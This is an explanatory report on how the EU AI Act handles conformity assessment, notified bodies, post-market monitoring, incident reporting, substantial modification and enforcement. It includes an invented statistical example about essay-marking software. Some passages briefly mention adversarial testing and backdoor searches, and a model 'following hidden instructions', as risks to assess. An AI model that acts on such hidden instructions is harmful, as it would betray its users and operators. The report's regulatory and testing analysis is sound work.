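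Read literally, the word "use" would also bar a notified body from screening its own job applicants with CV-ranking software, because that is a high-risk system. But the previous paragraph of the article permits a body to use assessed systems that it needs for its operations, so lawmakers presumably did not intend a complete ban.

Few certification firms employ people who can design adversarial glasses or search a model's parameters for tampering, so many will want to subcontract this work. They may do so if the subcontractor meets Article 31, but they remain fully responsible for the result, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 33 AI Act Subsidiaries of notified bodies and subcontracting*. The provider must also agree, so it could reject a specialist laboratory known for breaking systems like its own. The notified body could then refuse the certificate for lack of evidence, but it would risk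 losing the customer. A notified body also needs enough expertise of its own to judge a subcontractor's work, so it cannot rely on subcontractors for all its knowledge of AI.

### The codes that define a body's scope

A designation covers only certain kinds of AI system. The Digital Omnibus added Annex XIV, a list of codes that firms must use in their applications and authorities must use in their notifications.

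| Codes | What they identify | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AIP | The product law that covers the system | 11 |
| AIB | The type of biometric system: remote identification, categorisation or emotion recognition | 3 |
| AIH | The technology, such as systems that process text, or images and video | 8 |

A firm assessing software that looks for tumours in scans would need AIP 0111 (medical devices) and AIH 0204 (systems that process images and video). If the manufacturer added a language model to draft the radiologist's report, the firm would also need AIH 0301 (generative AI and systems built on general-purpose models). For the stadium's face identification system, the firm would need AIB 0201 and AIH 0204.

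AI agents are harder to classify. AIH 0401 covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI", but most current agents run on general-purpose models, which AIH 0301 covers. A cautious firm would apply for both codes. No code covers skill in security testing, so a body's entry in the Commission's public list will show that it may assess image systems, for example, but not whether its staff can test them by attacking them.

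There are no codes for recruitment, credit scoring or the other Annex III uses that providers assess themselves. If the Commission extended outside assessment to these uses, it could add codes by delegated act.

### Shortcuts for existing product assessors

The Omnibus makes designation easier for firms that already assess products such as lifts or medical devices. A firm can submit a single application under the AI Act and its product law, and the authorities carry out one joint assessment. This is possible only where the product law provides for such a procedure, so in some sectors lawmakers may have to amend that law first. A firm that works under several product laws needs to apply only once, and its AI Act designation covers them all.

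Existing product assessors may also check high-risk AI against Articles 8 to 15 before they are designated under the AI Act, but they must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. The EU's Omnibus text leaves three doubts about how far this interim power extends.

A firm notified under existing product law may assess high-risk AI systems only if an authority has already checked its independence, integrity and expertise against four paragraphs of Article 31 as part of that notification. One of those paragraphs requires staff with experience of AI systems. An authority that approved a firm to inspect lifts ten years ago is unlikely to have checked for that experience. Firms that assess medical software are more likely to qualify.

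The power also mentions only Articles 8 to 15, but the same amendment requires an assessment of the provider's quality management system under Article 17. Lawmakers probably meant the power to cover the whole assessment, because the power exists "for the purposes of that conformity assessment".

The most serious doubt is about when the power ends. Recital 18 describes it as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, until late January 2028. On that reading, the power would expire six months before anybody had to use an assessor, because the duties for Annex I systems begin on 2 August 2028. Article 43(3) contains no end date, and recitals are not binding, so it makes more sense to let firms that apply in time continue until the authority decides. Otherwise a firm that applied on the last day would have about six months to obtain its designation and finish its customers' assessments. If an assessment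 takes 6 to 12 months, as AESIA reported for medical devices in Spain, those customers would have to start between August 2027 and February 2028.

The interim power covers only AI in products, so assessors of biometric systems need a full designation, and they need it sooner. If an assessment takes 6 to 12 months, a notified body must be ready to start between December 2026 and June 2027 for a provider to have its certificate by 2 December 2027. Without an accreditation certificate, the objection period is two months, so the notification must be made between October 2026, which has already passed, and April 2027.

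A shortage of notified bodies would mostly hurt newcomers, who would have to wait for an assessment while competitors kept selling exempt systems launched before the deadline.

### How many authorities and assessors there are

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reported in March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming authorities, that the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, published a fuller account on 17 June 2026.

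| Status in June 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both types of authority designated | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| Draft law, announcement or one authority only | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Neither designated | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

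Neither source gives the number of notified bodies, but the table shows where designation could have begun. Italy was the only one of the EU's five largest economies in the first group. A firm has to apply in its own country, so TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland and other large German certifiers depend on the German authorities for designation. A group with a subsidiary elsewhere could apply through that subsidiary, if the subsidiary itself met the requirements.

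Germany was better prepared than the table may suggest. The Bundesnetzagentur, the country's network regulator, explains in *Notification* that the authorities that already approve assessors under product laws will also do so under the AI Act, unless German lawmakers decide otherwise. It therefore expects to handle applications for radio equipment. No existing authority has an equivalent role for biometric systems, which no product law covers as such.

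Finland and Ireland each named four notifying authorities and Slovenia named five, divided by type of product or system. This means people who know the sector handle the applications, but each authority then needs its own knowledge of AI. The Commission planned guidelines on the competences of assessment bodies and the designation procedure, according to a document on IPEX, a platform for exchanging information between EU parliaments. Common guidelines would help small authorities most.

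### What the assessors expect

Well before the Omnibus, Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that late national laws would leave too few designated bodies when the duties began (*European Artificial Intelligence Act*, position paper, 2025). Firms could not formally seek designation until their country had passed its law, and the procedure would then take more time. The association feared that backlogs would keep new devices from patients.

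The association was less worried about staff. Its members had assessed AI in medical devices for years, and it expected them to build capacity smoothly. It saw the main difficulties as administrative and legal. It did not consider missing standards an insurmountable problem either, though it expected them to raise costs for manufacturers and assessors. Since the association's members sell assessments, they have an interest in appearing ready and in getting approval quickly. Their experience is also mostly with safety and clinical performance, and the association asked in its paper for guidance on how to assess risks to fundamental rights.

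The paper says notified bodies may struggle to get test data, a problem that gets less attention than staff numbers. To run its own tests, a notified body needs good data that the provider did not use to build the system. Such data sets are scarce in medicine, and the EU's planned system for sharing health data will not be fully working in time. Even access to the provider's own data requires security measures and data protection agreements that both sides may find too demanding. Without independent data, a notified body may end up repeating the provider's tests on the provider's data, which makes its power to test a system itself much less useful.

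Team-NB assumed that the duties would start in August 2027, so its members have another year under the Omnibus. Team-NB also asked for a quick route through the existing medical device designations, which the interim power partly provides.

Demand could fall as well. In September 2026, German assessment companies warned that a planned reform of the medical device rules could take those devices out of the AI Act's direct scope (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026). That change would probably remove a large share of the AI products that need an assessor, and the companies that gave the warning would lose business.

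### The precedent of medical devices

The EU has already introduced new rules before enough assessors were ready. Its Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, required every notified body to be designated again under stricter criteria. When the Commission proposed extra time in January 2023, it reported that 36 bodies had been designated. By October 2022, they had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. More than 21,000 certificates under the old rules were due to expire in 2023 and the first five months of 2024. At the pace they were then working, the bodies expected to have issued only about 7,000 new ones by the end of that period.

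Lawmakers extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. The number of designated bodies took years to rise to about 50.

The AI Act should not produce a backlog on that scale. It does not require systems already on sale to get new certificates, and only biometric systems and certain products need an assessor. But medical device assessors had decades of practice and a large existing market when their rules changed. A firm that wants to assess emotion recognition has to hire staff and develop test methods without knowing how many customers it will have. If harmonised standards appear soon, most of those customers may choose to assess their own systems. Some would-be assessors may sensibly wait, which would make a shortage in 2027 more likely.

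The AI duties for medical devices begin in August 2028, just as the same notified bodies face the last rush of manufacturers who need new device certificates by the end of that year.

### What an assessment costs

The Commission estimated in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act that verification would cost the supplier of a high-risk system €3,000 to €7,500. It assumed an average system worth about €170,000, so the cost would be roughly 2% to 4% of the system's value. The supporting study, by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies, estimated that setting up a new quality management system would cost much more, €193,000 to €330,000. Companies that already have such a system, as medical device makers do, would avoid most of that cost.

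The estimate for verification looks too low for an assessment that includes serious security testing. Two specialists who spend ten working days attacking a system, at an assumed rate of €1,000 a day each, would cost €20,000, excluding any review of the technical documentation. A notified body that charged €7,500 could probably afford to review documents and little else. The figures are also five years old and predate the final text of the Act.

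Providers can compare quotes, so price affects how thorough an assessment is. A notified body that routinely runs its own attacks on a system will charge more than one that accepts the provider's report, yet both issue the same certificate. Article 31 requires bodies to take account of a provider's size and the complexity of its system, which helps small firms but does not stop bodies that test less from undercutting more thorough ones.

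### The assessor's customer

The provider chooses its notified body, pays it, and can go to another one for its next product. This gives the notified body a financial interest in keeping the provider as a customer, and even an honest one may accept a test report that it would have questioned if someone else were paying.

The breast implant scandal is the best-known warning. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland as its assessor in 1997. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP between 1998 and 2008 but never discovered that the company was using industrial silicone. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. By then, surgeons had implanted PIP products in hundreds of thousands of women worldwide.

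Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed on medical advice, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that inspecting the manufacturer's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. In February 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in her case that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The Court also held that notified bodies exist partly to protect patients, but left the conditions for claiming damages to national law.

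National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because the assessor had no reason for suspicion. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same court accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. In France, an appeal court cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, the country's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018, and a Paris appeal court found the company negligent in 2021.

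The 2017 ruling interpreted an old medical device directive, so it does not settle what assessors must do under the AI Act. A court could well reason similarly, though, because Annex VII also lets notified bodies test and inspect without requiring them to do so in every case. If stewards at the stadium reported far more false alerts than the certificate suggested, the notified body would probably have to act before its next scheduled audit. Without such a warning, a person wrongly stopped because of a weak assessment might find it hard to win damages. These warnings will probably be rarer than with implants, because a rupture sends the patient to a doctor.

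### How well the safeguards answer the problem

Defenders of the system can point to the ban on consultancy, the notifying authority's supervision, compulsory insurance and the damage a scandal does to an assessor's reputation. Insurance may help because an insurer that expects to pay for negligent assessments has a reason to ask how the notified body tests. But the insurer has that reason only if injured people can sue, which can take years, as it did in the implant cases.

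After the scandal, the EU made unannounced visits to medical device manufacturers compulsory, at least once every five years. Experts from the Commission and other member states also join the national authority in inspecting a notified body before its designation. The AI Act contains neither rule. Other member states can object to a new notified body for AI, but they may have as little as two weeks to do so, and they decide without having visited it.

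Article 31 also leaves out a rule from the EU's 2008 template for product laws that the pay of managers and assessors may not depend on the number of assessments or their results. The article's general duty of impartiality probably rules out a bonus for each certificate issued, but an explicit ban would have been easier to enforce. The article sets no limit on how much of a body's income may come from one provider, although a body that earned half its fees from a single company would find it very hard to refuse that company a certificate.

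Notifying authorities could choose the assessor themselves, as the Commission will for biometric systems under the AI Office, and set fees on a fixed scale. Thorough assessors would then no longer lose business to cheaper ones. This would require changing the law and could work only where several notified bodies hold the same codes.

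## Monitoring, changes and enforcement after a system is on sale

An assessment before sale covers one version of a system, on test data chosen in advance. Once the system is on sale, customers feed it new kinds of data, the provider updates the software, and people find unplanned uses for it. The Act requires providers and deployers to monitor systems for failures and report them, and it lets public authorities test systems themselves. Notified bodies do not examine recruitment tools or credit-scoring systems, so an authority may be the first outsider to test one.

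### Logs and the deployer's duties

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must automatically record events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring, and let the deployer monitor the system's operation. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the provider decides which events are relevant. If a CV-ranking tool logs only crashes, for example, people can't use the logs to find out why it ranked an applicant low.

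Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months will sometimes be too short. A rejected applicant, for example, may need longer to find out that software was involved and bring a claim.

Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it operates, and pass relevant information to the provider. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority.

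Logs record what a system did but not whether it was right. A hospital usually learns later whether a patient had a tumour, but an employer never learns whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well. The logs of a CV-ranking tool therefore don't show its most harmful errors, which are rejections of good applicants. The provider has to look for these errors in other ways, for example by comparing selection rates between groups or submitting simulated applications.

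### The monitoring plan

Article 72 requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, so waiting for complaints is not enough. The provider must also check whether the system still meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks. Police forces do not have to share sensitive operational data, so the providers of some police systems will have little to analyse.

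Where relevant, the analysis must cover interaction with other AI systems. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to alert nurses after the operation. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. The alerts then get worse, although the system that produces them has not changed. Each provider monitors its own product, so the hospital may be the only one able to notice.

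The provider must write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. The 2024 text required the Commission to set a mandatory template for these plans. The European Union removed that power in the Omnibus to give providers more flexibility. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties begin. A provider that applies to a notified body in mid-2027 will have to write its plan before the guidance is due.

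The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, and the *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists 2 August 2026 as the starting date. However, the two articles have no practical effect until the postponed classification rule applies.

### An invented example: software that marks essays

The Act sets no sample size or alarm limit, so a provider has to derive its own. The figures in this example are invented.

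A company sells software that marks school essays. It declares an error rate of 4%, where an error is a mark more than one grade away from the mark two examiners agree on. Each month, the company randomly selects 600 essays the software has marked, and examiners mark them again without seeing the software's marks.

If the true rate is still 4%, the sample should contain about 24 errors, but the number will vary by chance. The company sets its alarm limit three standard errors above the declared rate, where p is the declared rate and n is the sample size:

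Limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.04 + 3 × √(0.04 × 0.96/600) = 0.064

The alarm therefore goes off at 39 errors. If the true error rate is 4%, this happens in about 1 month in 400. A limit of two standard errors, or 5.6%, would catch a rise in errors sooner, but the company would have roughly a 30% chance of at least one false alarm each year.

The stricter limit makes small changes harder to detect. If the true rate doubles to 8%, a single month's sample has a 93% chance of setting off the alarm. If it rises to 6%, the chance is about one in three each month. A sample of 2,400 essays would lower the limit to 5.2% but cost four times as much. Waiting six months and combining the ordinary samples would lower it to about 5% at no extra cost.

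In the fifth month, the examiners find 41 errors, or 6.8%. The company takes these steps.

1. It checks the sample and the examiners' marks for mistakes, and saves the logs and the current version of the software.
2. It looks for a pattern. Schools had scanned 90 of the essays with a new phone app, and the software got 17 of those wrong, or 19%. It got 24 of the other 510 wrong, or 4.7%, which is consistent with the declared rate.
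3. It switches off automatic marking for phone scans and tells schools and resellers why.
4. It decides whether the fault endangers pupils' rights and whether it counts as a serious incident. Either would mean informing the authority.
5. It retrains the software on phone scans, tests it against limits set in advance, and checks whether the change requires a new conformity assessment.
6. It adds the hazard to its risk management file and repeats the cycle.

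The software marked 60,000 essays that month. About 9,000 of them were phone scans, so it probably gave around 1,700 of those the wrong mark. Article 20, on corrective action, requires the company to fix the software but does not expressly require anyone to mark those essays again.

### Corrective action

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system does not comply must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. A withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also requires customers to return or stop using systems they already have. The provider must tell its distributors and, where applicable, deployers and importers.

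If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes with the deployer that reported the problem, and inform the market surveillance authority and any notified body that certified the system.

### Serious incidents

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes, according to the definition in Osborne Clarke's text of the Act:

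- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report the incident to the authority of the member state where it happened. The report is due as soon as the provider has established a link between the incident and the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. There are also final deadlines, which run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident.

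| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, which harms people's collective interests in several member states | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

An incomplete first report is acceptable if the provider needs more time to investigate. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

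The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how to apply these terms. A malfunction includes any failure to reach the performance stated in the technical documentation, so the essay software's high error rate would qualify. A malfunction becomes a serious incident only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the listed harms. Harm is indirect when, for example, a wrong analysis of a scan leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. Deployers should inform the provider within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer has to take over the provider's reporting duties.

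The most questionable part of the draft is its limit on reporting breaches of fundamental rights. The Act's definition covers any breach of obligations that protect these rights, but the draft would require reports only for breaches that significantly interfere with them "on a large scale". A provider would have to report a recruitment tool that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity, but might not have to report a false face match that led police to arrest one innocent person. The Commission reasonably wants to spare authorities too many minor reports, but the number of people affected is a poor way to filter them because a single breach can be very serious for the person concerned.

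The provider must correct a dangerous system at once, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A quick software update could be such an alteration. It seems safest to disable the faulty function first, keep an exact copy of the system and its logs, and contact the authority before installing the update.

Under the AI Act, some providers have to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because other laws already require them to report other incidents. These are providers of medical devices, and providers of Annex III systems who have equivalent duties under other EU laws. For example, if imaging software misses a tumour, medical device law applies. If the software misses tumours mainly in patients with dark skin, that could also be discrimination, which the provider would have to report under the AI Act.

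The European Commission consulted on the guidance and a reporting form until 7 November 2025. The guidance still appears to be a draft, with some gaps. For example, a sentence on when providers should involve their notified body is cut off before the answer.

### When a change requires a new assessment

Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with the same customer. A substantial modification is an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

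For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them by the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A general statement that the model will improve over time is unlikely to be enough, because Annex IV requires a detailed description of the changes and of the technical solutions that keep the system compliant.

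This gives providers a reason to describe as many future changes as possible in the first assessment. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice, since a broad first assessment costs more but avoids later ones. A notified body can object to a plan that is too vague, but under internal control only the provider judges the plan before the system goes on sale.

Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's guide to EU product rules, a provider does not have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. For example, if a new camera changes the images that a face identification system receives, the provider would have to repeat the accuracy tests but could probably reuse the documents on who handles complaints.

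The Commission is also preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr recommends that they include criteria, lists of changes that do and do not count, and examples that engineers can use. The paper, written for the think tank CERRE with support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft among others, argues that routine updates should normally not count. It acknowledges that many small updates can add up to a large change, and suggests that the Commission consider periodic checks for this. These checks seem worth the extra work, because a provider could otherwise replace most of a system piece by piece without ever reassessing it.

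### Retraining, a new language model and a new use

Routine retraining is the easiest case. Suppose the maker of the CV-ranking tool planned in its first assessment to retrain the tool every quarter on recent applications. The plan names the data sources and requires each version to pass the original tests for bias and accuracy before release. A version that passes is not a substantial modification. A tool that its maker retrains in batches may not "continue to learn" after sale, but the general definition of a substantial modification also excludes planned changes, so the result should be the same. Retraining on staff attendance records would not be a planned change if the plan never mentioned such data.

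Replacing the underlying language model is harder to classify. It is safer to treat the new model as a substantial modification unless the provider's plan covers the replacement in detail and includes new security tests. The provider could argue that it had planned to move to newer versions and had specified the tests each must pass, but it could not have assessed a model that did not exist yet. The new model may also have weaknesses that the old tests do not cover, such as following hidden instructions that its predecessor ignored. If the supplier changes the model without telling the provider, the provider may not know that it has to consider whether the change is a substantial modification.

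A new use often requires a new assessment even if the software stays the same. Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants and starts using it to decide on promotions. This very likely requires a new assessment, because Annex III lists recruitment and promotion as separate uses. It is less clear whether the retailer needs one to extend a tool assessed for entry-level jobs to management jobs, since both fall under the same listed use. The applicants, relevant skills and likely errors would differ, so the original tests would provide little evidence of the tool's accuracy for management jobs.

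Deployers can also change a system's behaviour through its settings, for example by lowering the score that applicants need to be shortlisted. If the provider offers that setting and tested the whole permitted range, the change was presumably foreseen. This gives providers a good reason to restrict settings to values they have tested.

Under a separate test, older systems that are exempt under Article 111(2) lose the exemption if their design changes significantly. Routine retraining probably would not end the exemption, but a new language model probably would. A new use could also end it, even with no change to the software. The literal wording covers only changes in design, but a recital equates "significant change" with substantial modification, which includes a change of purpose, so providers should not rely on the literal reading.

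### When a deployer or reseller becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk use. If it only puts its name on the system, a contract may divide the duties differently.

A retailer that extends its recruitment tool to promotions would become the provider of the modified tool. It would have to carry out a conformity assessment, although it may have no access to the training data and no staff who understand the model.

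It can be hard to tell when a company has repurposed a general-purpose assistant. Setting up a chatbot to rank CVs clearly counts, but Schnurr asks what happens if a company gives the same chatbot to all its staff and some in human resources use it to summarise or compare CVs. Many employers would become providers without realising it if every such use counted, but excluding all of them would let a company avoid the Act by never officially approving what its recruiters do every day. Agents may also start ranking applicants as part of a broader task without anyone having decided to use them for that.

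Once another company has taken over as provider of a system, the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system, but under the amended Article 25(2) it must still supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give test access.

The exception for providers that forbid changing their system "into a high-risk AI system" suits systems that are not already high-risk, such as an ordinary chatbot. A recruitment tool is high-risk from the start, so its maker probably cannot use the exception to refuse to help the retailer.

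Schnurr points out other gaps. The Act does not specify where the restriction must appear or whether the provider has to enforce it by technical means. A supplier that has excluded high-risk uses might still have to cooperate under Article 25(4) if its system becomes a component of a high-risk one, because that paragraph contains no exception for such suppliers. The Act also does not seem to require the company that modifies a system to tell the original provider, which may therefore learn that it is no longer responsible only when someone asks for its documents.

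### What authorities can inspect and test

Market surveillance authorities can require full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, remotely where appropriate. The EU's general law on product checks, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, also lets them make unannounced inspections and buy products under a false identity. An authority could test the CV-ranking tool without the provider's help by posing as a small employer, buying the tool and sending it pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name.

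Under Article 74(13), an authority can access source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has either exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, a note by the law firm CMS, argues that even with these conditions the power is probably excessive in most cases, because the code may be enormous, change constantly and be too difficult for most authorities to interpret.

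Source code is often the wrong thing for a market surveillance authority to ask for, because the behaviour of a machine-learning system depends mostly on the parameters it learned in training. Annex VII expressly lets a notified body see the parameters, while Article 74(13), which covers market surveillance authorities, mentions only source code. An authority that wants to search for the worst-case attack on a model would have to argue that the parameters count as source code, or rely on its general power to demand technical data about a product.

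Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, have separate powers under Article 77. CMS counts 208 of these bodies. Since the Omnibus, they request documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer where necessary. If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone has broken the law, the body can ask the authority to organise a test of the system, and the authority must involve the body closely in the test. An equality body that suspects a recruitment tool of discrimination can therefore get a technical test even if it employs no engineers. These powers only work if the market surveillance authority exists and has the staff to help.

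Article 84 requires the Commission to designate at least one EU testing support structure for AI, which can test products at an authority's request, give independent advice and develop new test methods. Small countries have the most to gain, since few could afford their own team of specialists in attacking AI models.

### Risky and misclassified systems

When an authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate the system under Article 79. If the system breaks the rules, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period of at most 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country. Other member states and the Commission have three months to object. If one does, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified. Under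 Article 82, an authority can also demand action on a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk, and Article 80 covers providers that wrongly claimed this exemption. The authority evaluates the classification and can order the provider to bring the system into compliance. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the requirements. Authorities can use the EU database to find systems to check, but the Omnibus shortened the entries, so they have to ask providers for the reasoning behind each claim.

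According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page, complaints from individuals will be essential to effective enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can submit one. New York's experience with its hiring law suggests authorities should not rely on complaints.

### The AI Office's new powers

Providers whose systems come under the AI Office, such as those built on the provider's own general-purpose model, report serious incidents to the Office instead of a national authority. Employers and other deployers outside the provider's group remain under national supervision.

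Articles 75a to 75d give the Office all the powers of a market surveillance authority and regulate how it uses them. The Office can order a company to give it access to an AI system, to explain the system, and to keep data and documents. Its officials can inspect premises, copy records, question staff, and seal rooms or files. It can appoint outside experts and recover its costs from companies that broke the rules.

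Before finding an infringement, the Office must send the company its preliminary findings. The company can offer commitments. The Office may make these binding and then close the case, but it can reopen the case if the company breaks them. The Office must publish its final decisions, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

A national authority that suspects that one of these systems breaks the rules can ask the Office to act. The Office has up to four months to say whether it will, and during that time a recruitment tool could keep unlawfully rejecting people every day.

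A shortage of staff may limit enforcement more than anything else. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the Office but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure. The Office also supervises general-purpose models. Uuk reported that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. In an open letter, three civil-society groups, joined by the researcher Stuart Russell and others, urged the EU to build the capacity to verify what such companies declare about themselves.

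### Fines

Article 99 sets maximum fines as a fixed amount or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Infringement | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using or selling a banned AI system | €35 million or 7% |
| Breaching the listed duties of providers, deployers, notified bodies and others | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |

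Fines for small and medium-sized enterprises are capped at the lower of the two figures. The Omnibus extended this to small mid-caps, except for fines over banned systems. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million that breaches its duties as a provider can now be fined at most €3 million instead of €15 million.

The Omnibus also added the duties to cooperate under Article 25(2) and (4) to the €15 million category. A model supplier that refuses to give a recruitment firm the necessary information now risks a fine as well as a contract dispute.

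The list for that category does not include Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reports. An authority could probably still fine a provider that had no procedures for either, because a provider's quality management system must include them. If a provider has good procedures but conceals one incident, the fine may depend on national law, since member states must set penalties for all infringements. The AI Office can fine breaches of any applicable provision under Article 75c, so this doubt does not arise there.

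The Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on companies that ignore its orders. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be about €1.4 million a day.

### How many national authorities are ready

Nine member states had designated both types of authority in the Future of Life Institute's June 2026 count. Germany's implementing law took effect on 29 July 2026, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026), an AI-written, human-reviewed article for a Swedish news site. Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* page describes how the network regulator will collect the other German authorities' details and report them to the Commission. Germany probably brings the total to at least ten, and other countries may have followed since June.

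Three of the eight countries on the Commission's list of contact points in spring 2026 (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) had not yet finalised their decisions. The Commission can start infringement proceedings against countries that missed the August 2025 deadline.

CMS's note gives the very different impression that every member state had complied and that the EU had around 2,000 market surveillance authorities for AI. The number seems to come from lists of existing product authorities, which include the Greek recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. Many of these bodies know their products well, but being listed does not mean they have the legal mandate, money or staff to test AI. The figure is better evidence of how divided supervision could become. Two authorities could reach opposite conclusions about the same recruitment tool, and the Commission could take months to resolve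 the disagreement.

### Whether monitoring finds what testing missed

No provider has yet had to monitor a system under Article 72, so the evidence comes mainly from American medicine. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of a widely used program that warns hospitals when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer, Epic, had reported that the program would score a patient with sepsis above one without it in 76% to 83% of comparisons. Among about 27,700 patients at the university's hospital, the figure was 63%. Guessing would give 50%. The program missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts during 18% of hospital stays. Epic disputed the findings.

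Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale reported in 2025 that 60 of 950 AI-enabled medical devices authorised in the United States had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Some of the faults may have had nothing to do with the AI, and the count leaves out faults that nobody noticed. Still, the recalls show that serious problems often surface soon after sale, when monitoring should be most intensive.

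The sepsis case is stronger evidence for independent testing during use than for monitoring by the provider, because a customer's researchers found the problem. They could compare each alert with what later happened to the patient, and they had the time and statistical training to do it. Article 26 would require a European hospital to monitor such a system and pass relevant findings to the provider, but it does not require a study like this one, and most hospitals could not easily do one.
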